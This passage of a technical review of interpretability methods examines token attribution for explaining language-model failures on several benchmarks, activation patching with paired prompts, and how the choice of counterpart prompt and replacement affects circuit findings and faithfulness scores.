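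|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Passed the filter | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Excluded: output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Excluded: no identifiable first wrong token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Excluded: no suitable alternative | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Excluded: logit gap too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The rates imply that about 196 of 926 failures (21%) passed. The published exclusions do not quite match these rates and would leave 13.5% for IFEval instead of 20.8%. An appendix reports 57 clean cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but the rates imply about 145, so it is unclear how many failures each analysis covered.

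### What a fifth of the failures can show about the rest

The filter keeps only failures in which the model went wrong at one identifiable token and could have recovered by choosing a different one. It probably excludes many in which the model lacked the ability to solve the task, whichever token it chose. It may also exclude failures in which small errors built up over many steps, which Tan and colleagues say their method cannot yet handle.

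Patterns among the remaining cases may therefore not hold for failures in general. In a comparison of 20 clean IFEval cases, Tan and colleagues attributed 70% solely to the model giving too little weight to relevant words. If this share holds for all clean IFEval cases, which are 20.8% of the failures, then clean cases with this cause make up about 15% of all failures (0.208 × 0.70). Without further assumptions, the overall share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the excluded failures had the same cause, to 94%, if all of them did.

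The excluded failures include the more than 40% of EvalPlus failures that had no identifiable first wrong token, perhaps because the program's whole approach was mistaken. If so, there is no single prediction to explain or to contrast with an alternative.

Differences between benchmarks are also hard to interpret because the filter removed different kinds of failure from each. It kept MATH failures at twice the rate of failures from the other benchmarks, and it removed programming failures mainly at a step that removed no IFEval failures. Comparing the kept and removed failures by length, topic and type of error would show how unusual the kept ones are, and would not require an alternative token.

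A strict filter is still a reasonable way to find clear examples, since one is enough to show that a model can ignore the word "commas" in an instruction. Showing how often that happens requires a representative sample.

### Trying other alternatives

Tan and colleagues considered relaxing the recovery requirement, so that an alternative could be plausible without leading to a correct answer. They tested whether this would change the explanations by explaining 12 random cases with three additional alternatives each. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong output were the same as with the original alternative. They conclude that the qualitative findings are stable.

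The test offers limited reassurance because the wrong token was the same in every comparison, so much of the evidence for it should have stayed the same anyway. Changing the foil should mainly affect the negative attributions, which mark evidence for the foil, but the published overlap covers only positive ones. The study's most common diagnosis, that relevant words got too little weight, depends on the negative attributions. The 12 cases also already had a foil, so the test provides little evidence about the failures that never had one.

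### Patterns across benchmarks, model sizes and training

For each clean case, Tan and colleagues first looked at a heatmap of the input tokens. If the heatmap didn't explain the error, they drew an attribution graph, which traces how token contributions pass from layer to layer. Heatmaps were enough in most IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus cases. They explained 34 of the 57 cases in the appendix's set.

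On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens. In the itinerary, the word "commas" should have counted strongly against writing a comma, but in the 0.6-billion-parameter model it did not. The second pattern, frequent in EvalPlus and GAIA2, was too much weight on irrelevant tokens. In one programming task, the model had to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which may come in either order. The model wrote a range starting at "a" instead of at the smaller number, and the heatmap showed a strong influence from "(a" in the first line of the function.

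These labels involve considerable judgment. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed in 83% of a further set of EvalPlus cases. The first pattern also follows partly from how the question is posed. When a model prefers the wrong token, the evidence for the right one must have been too weak, so an analyst who knows which words matter will often find that those words got too little weight. A comparison with a model that succeeds is more informative. In the itinerary, "commas" had a clear negative attribution in the 4-billion-parameter model.

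Tan and colleagues made this comparison for all the IFEval cases, using models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger models usually ranked the right token above the wrong one. On balance, the instruction in the prompt clearly counted against the wrong token in the larger models, but not in the smallest. When the larger models failed, their attributions were much like those of the smallest model.

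They also followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They collected failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and explained the same token pairs at later stages. The model's preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The largest changes in attribution came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mostly because the task description and the answer so far stopped favouring the wrong token. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed much less.

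Tan and colleagues see these shifts as evidence that larger models and further training bring genuine improvement rather than superficial fixes. But the selection of cases exaggerates the trend. The starting model got every case wrong by a clear margin, so almost any other model would do better on this set, even one that makes just as many errors elsewhere. Tracking cases that the starting model got right would show how many new errors the other models make. The attributions also roughly add up to the logit gap, so their total must turn negative when the gap does, and the only new information is which parts of the prompt account for the change.

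### Checks on the attributions

Masking tests support the claim that the highlighted tokens matter. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked tokens in order of attribution until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a related method called CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient, which failed in two cases. They suggest using heatmaps to find which words of a prompt to rewrite. However, a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still not choose the right one.

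*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in AttnLRP that no choice of foil can fix. When a model multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP gives each half of the credit. Suppose it multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the numbers get credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The attributions depend on the order of multiplication, even though the result is the same and setting any of the three numbers to zero would reduce it by 24. Small differences in credit between highlighted words may therefore reflect how programmers wrote the model's code.

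### Where attribution gave no answer

Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with attribution graphs. In the first round of labelling, the annotators assigned patterns to 18 of 21 IFEval cases but only 5 of 16 MATH cases. In one failure, the model had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is approximately 1.4 and had to produce the next digit. It chose 0 instead of the correct digit, 1. The foil is clear, but every relevant number in the prompt supports both digits because the error lies in the calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead of whole tokens. In another MATH case, most of the preference for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text, and almost none came from the preceding reasoning steps.

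Attribution graphs did help with some failures that heatmaps left unclear. In one example, the model had to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of an opening bracket. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both tokens, even though the logit gap of 5.25 made "First" about 190 times as likely as the bracket. The graph showed that evidence for the bracket became stronger than evidence for "First" at layer 16, but that this reversed in later layers.

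Such graphs do not yet sort failures into types. Tan and colleagues grouped the 23 cases that heatmaps had not explained by how the preference for the wrong token grew from layer to layer. They then grouped the same cases by where the preference came from, such as the surrounding words or the marker at the start. The two groupings agreed no more than expected by chance.

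## Choosing paired prompts to locate a behaviour inside a model

Attributions to the words of a prompt could not explain why a model got a digit of $(1.0175)^{20}$ wrong, because the error arose in the calculation. To study a calculation, researchers attribute the output to the model's internal parts instead of its inputs. They still need a reference for comparison, so they usually pair a prompt that produces the behaviour with a reference prompt that differs from it in one respect.

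### Activation patching step by step

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each word separately. Each part outputs a list of numbers, called its activation, for the later layers to use. Activation patching measures how much a part matters by replacing its activation with one from a different run.

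"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs for such a pair:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the counterpart and record the output.
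3. Run it on the counterpart again, but overwrite one part's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.

Repeating the third run for every part shows which ones matter. Let $d$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", its foil. The effect of patching a part is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{counterpart}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{counterpart}}}$$

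Suppose $d$ is 3.5 for the original and −3.5 for the counterpart, and patching one head raises it from −3.5 to −1.4. The effect is 2.1/7 = 0.3, so this head alone restores 30% of the difference.

Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the counterpart into the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the original shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the counterpart shows which are necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply the answer by itself, restoring just one brings the behaviour back, but breaking just one changes nothing. If the answer needs both heads, breaking just one destroys the behaviour, but restoring just one does not bring it back.

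Patching every part separately is slow in a large model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library whose recommended method estimates all the effects together. The method applies integrated gradients to the activations, with the counterpart prompt as the reference. A part with identical activations in both runs therefore scores zero, even if the model could not produce the answer without it.

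### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with the indirect object, the person who receives something. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

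Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit, the subset of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that is responsible for this behaviour. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three types do most of the work:

- Duplicate Token heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and where.
- S-Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
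- Name Mover heads copy the name that is left, "Mary", to the output.

Some heads make the right answer less likely. Others are backups, which copy the name only when researchers disable the regular Name Movers. An experiment that disables the regular Name Movers one at a time can therefore underestimate how much each one normally contributes.

### Swapped roles and unrelated names

The role swap is one possible counterpart. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names, which also remove the repetition. Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names and kept the last.

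| Counterpart | What changes | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is repeated | Both names, their order, the fact that one is repeated, the grammar |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | All the names, and whether one is repeated | The grammar, the need for a name |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to | The first two names, and whether one is repeated | The last name, the grammar, the need for a name |

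The role swap isolates how the model chooses between two names that appear in both prompts. It cannot reveal parts that only detect a repeated name, because both prompts repeat a name. A counterpart with unrelated names can reveal those parts, along with the parts that carry the names themselves. None of the three counterparts isolates the parts that make the model predict a name next.

Zhang and Nanda ran the first and third versions on 500 sentences each. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

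| Type of head | Detected with swapped roles | Detected with the first two names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Negative Name Mover (works against the right name) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The heads' roles may explain why the results differ. After a role swap, "Mary" is still in the prompt, so patching the S-Inhibition heads steers the Name Movers back to it. Restoring all the S-Inhibition heads together recovered the full logit difference. When the first two names are Alice and Bob, the Name Movers cannot be steered back to "Mary" because it is no longer in the prompt, and only their stored output contains it.

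Each pair therefore reveals a different step of the same mechanism, so an analyst who used only one pair would miss most of the other step. Zhang and Nanda recommend varying which words change whenever the task allows it.

### What makes a pair usable

The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, because patching copies activations position by position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with corrupted prompts, could not use patching for corruptions that delete words or insert distractions. It used patching for replaced words and misspellings, but only where the token counts matched. CircuitKIT drops mismatched pairs by default, but it can instead pad the shorter prompt with neutral tokens.

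This requirement limits which examples researchers can study. Wang and colleagues used only names that GPT-2 represents as a single token, so their circuit may not describe how the model handles names that span several tokens.

The counterpart also has to change the answer. Seth and colleagues distinguish answer-changing pairs, which might replace one country with another in a question about capitals, from answer-preserving pairs, which reword the prompt or add an irrelevant sentence. An answer-preserving pair gives the search almost nothing to explain, and the denominator in the formula for the effect is close to zero. CircuitKIT uses such pairs later to test whether a circuit it has already found keeps its score when the wording changes. An answer-changing counterpart does not need a single right answer. The sentence with Alice, Bob and Carol has none, but it removes the reason to prefer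 "Mary".

The new prompt should otherwise match the original and be one the model could plausibly be given. Adding random noise to the representation of the key word is easier than finding a matching prompt, but it can disrupt the mechanism under study. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the Name Movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name in ordinary sentences. Swapping the names' roles shifted this attention to the new correct name. When noise was added instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (26% and 21%), and restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered only about half the logit difference.

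### Faithfulness depends on what replaces the other parts

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces by itself. Researchers keep the circuit's activations and replace those of all other parts, often with activations from the counterpart. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

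where $m$ is the logit difference for the full model $N$, for the circuit $C$ alone, and for a model with every part replaced, $\varnothing$. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit.

The counterpart affects the faithfulness score even if the circuit's output stays the same. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit alone has 2.8. If the counterpart swaps the names' roles, replacing everything gives −3.5, so the faithfulness is 6.3/7 = 0.9. If the counterpart uses unrelated names, replacing everything gives about 0, so the faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

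The problem became widely known through *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when the replacement activations were averages over sentences with unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied details of the test, for example by using activations from single sentences instead of averages, or by replacing connections instead of whole heads. The recovered share was above 100% in some versions and below 0% in others.

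They attributed part of the problem to using activations from another prompt, which removes only the information that differs between the prompts. They showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing. The circuit needs the connection only when the activation is replaced with zeros, because zeros destroy the positions.

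An earlier study had judged three search algorithms against the circuit implied by replacing activations with zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit implied by replacing activations with those from another prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless the replacement is also specified. The effect can be large. In CircuitKIT's tests on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a circuit from one search method scored 1.00 when the parts outside it moved towards their counterpart activations, but only 0.22 when zeros replaced them.

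Mueller and colleagues responded by fixing the mapping from each prompt in the benchmark to its counterparts, because the counterpart largely defines the task. If a random name replaces one of the names, for example, the circuit has to favour the right name over a random one, which differs from producing the right name. Without a fixed mapping, two research groups using the benchmark could report scores for different tasks.

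A fixed mapping makes scores comparable, but it may favour methods that search with the same kind of replacement as the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one search method with two kinds of replacement. The error score measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

| Replacement used in the search | Error on the indirect-object task, GPT-2 | Recovery of a known circuit (higher is better) |
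|---|---|---|
| Counterpart activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The error test also replaced parts with counterpart activations. On a separate model that researchers trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, average activations were slightly better for finding the true connections. The two tests use different models and measures, but the reversal suggests that some of the large advantage in the first column comes from using the same kind of replacement in both the search and the test.

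### Four ways to hide a repeat in a protein

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of counterpart in models that treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment twice, either exactly or with some letters changed. The researchers hid one letter in one copy, and the model used the other copy to fill it in. To make the counterpart, they altered the other copy so that it no longer matched.

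Four kinds of counterpart went through the full comparison on a model called ESM-3:

- Similar letters: replace every amino acid with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution.
- Dissimilar letters: replace half of them with their least likely substitutes.
- Shuffling: keep the same amino acids but change their order.
- Masking: hide the whole copy.

For each kind, Pomerants and colleagues ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks by importance and added them to the circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%. Similar letters gave the smallest circuits overall, with about 14% of the model's parts for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. Dissimilar letters gave circuits of about the same size for exact repeats but larger ones for approximate repeats.

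The smallest circuits were mostly contained in the larger ones, especially for approximate repeats. Each circuit remained about as faithful when the researchers tested it with the other kinds of counterpart. They then repeated the search for individual neurons in the MLP blocks, using shuffling instead of similar letters to make the counterparts. This recovered 83% of the original neurons, and 74% of those that respond to biological groupings of amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterpart affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it reveals.

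This is consistent with the indirect-object results. All four protein counterparts remove the match between the two copies, so they test nearly the same thing, whereas the two ways of changing the names remove different information. The larger protein circuits may include parts that respond to whatever else the counterpart removes, such as the identity of every amino acid in the copy when it is masked. The overlap is also less surprising than it sounds, because a large circuit is more likely to contain a small one.

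### Pairs that lead to different conclusions

Multiple-choice questions are a clearer case of the pair changing the conclusion. A model has to work out which option is right and which letter belongs to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, made one kind of counterpart by swapping the right option's letter with another letter, and a second kind by swapping that option's text with another text. They then took the original prompt's activations at the line break after an option and copied them into the counterpart, either to the option with the same text or to the one with the same letter. The table shows the share of the right letter's logit that this restored.

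| Copied to the option with | Llama-3.2-3B, letters swapped | Llama-3.2-3B, texts swapped | Qwen3-8B, letters swapped | Qwen3-8B, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

With swapped letters, copying activations by text and by letter works about equally well. With swapped texts, copying by text works much better in Llama, while copying by letter works better in Qwen. An analyst who used only swapped letters would have missed this difference between the two models.

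Researchers can use this sensitivity by making a series of counterparts that each remove a little more information. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied how Gemma-2 2B works out a task from examples in the prompt, such as countries followed by their capitals. They replaced the information passing through the connections from the example answers to the end of the prompt. The model still did the task when the replacement came from other correct country–capital pairs, but performance largely collapsed when it came from arbitrary pairs of words. These connections therefore seem to carry the relation between country and capital, not the particular names. The replacement prompts kept the same template and token counts, so neither could explain the difference.

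### Whether a circuit holds on other examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompt pairs, but the average may describe few of those pairs well. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit varied widely between sentences, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores far above 100% and below 0% can cancel out and give a good average.

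In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits differ between examples of the same task. They used five models and six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest attributions as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

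When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. Under a stricter rule that kept only parts present in every example, average coverage fell to 38.5%. When the parts were individual neurons, median coverage was 3.9%, even under the looser rule. We can therefore infer little from the neurons that matter for one addition problem about which will matter for the next.

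The high figure for heads and blocks is less impressive because much the same parts appear in every task. On average, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Most of the shared parts are MLP blocks. Pairing a prompt with one that differs in only one detail should cancel out general-purpose processing, but a whole MLP block does many things at once, so its activation probably differs between almost any two prompts. Neuron circuits were much more specific, and disabling one hurt performance on its own task far more than disabling another task's circuit did.

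The parts included in a circuit depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Circuits that the main method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits that two different methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A circuit that recurs across examples may therefore still depend on the method that found it.

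The examples an analyst starts with can also determine how far a circuit generalises. In the protein study, circuits from exact repeats did not fully reproduce the model's performance on approximate repeats, but the circuit from approximate repeats worked on both. Its size does not seem to explain this. In ESM-3 it was larger than the others, but in a second model, ESM-C, the circuits for all the tasks contained about a quarter of the model's parts, and again only the one from approximate repeats worked on both.
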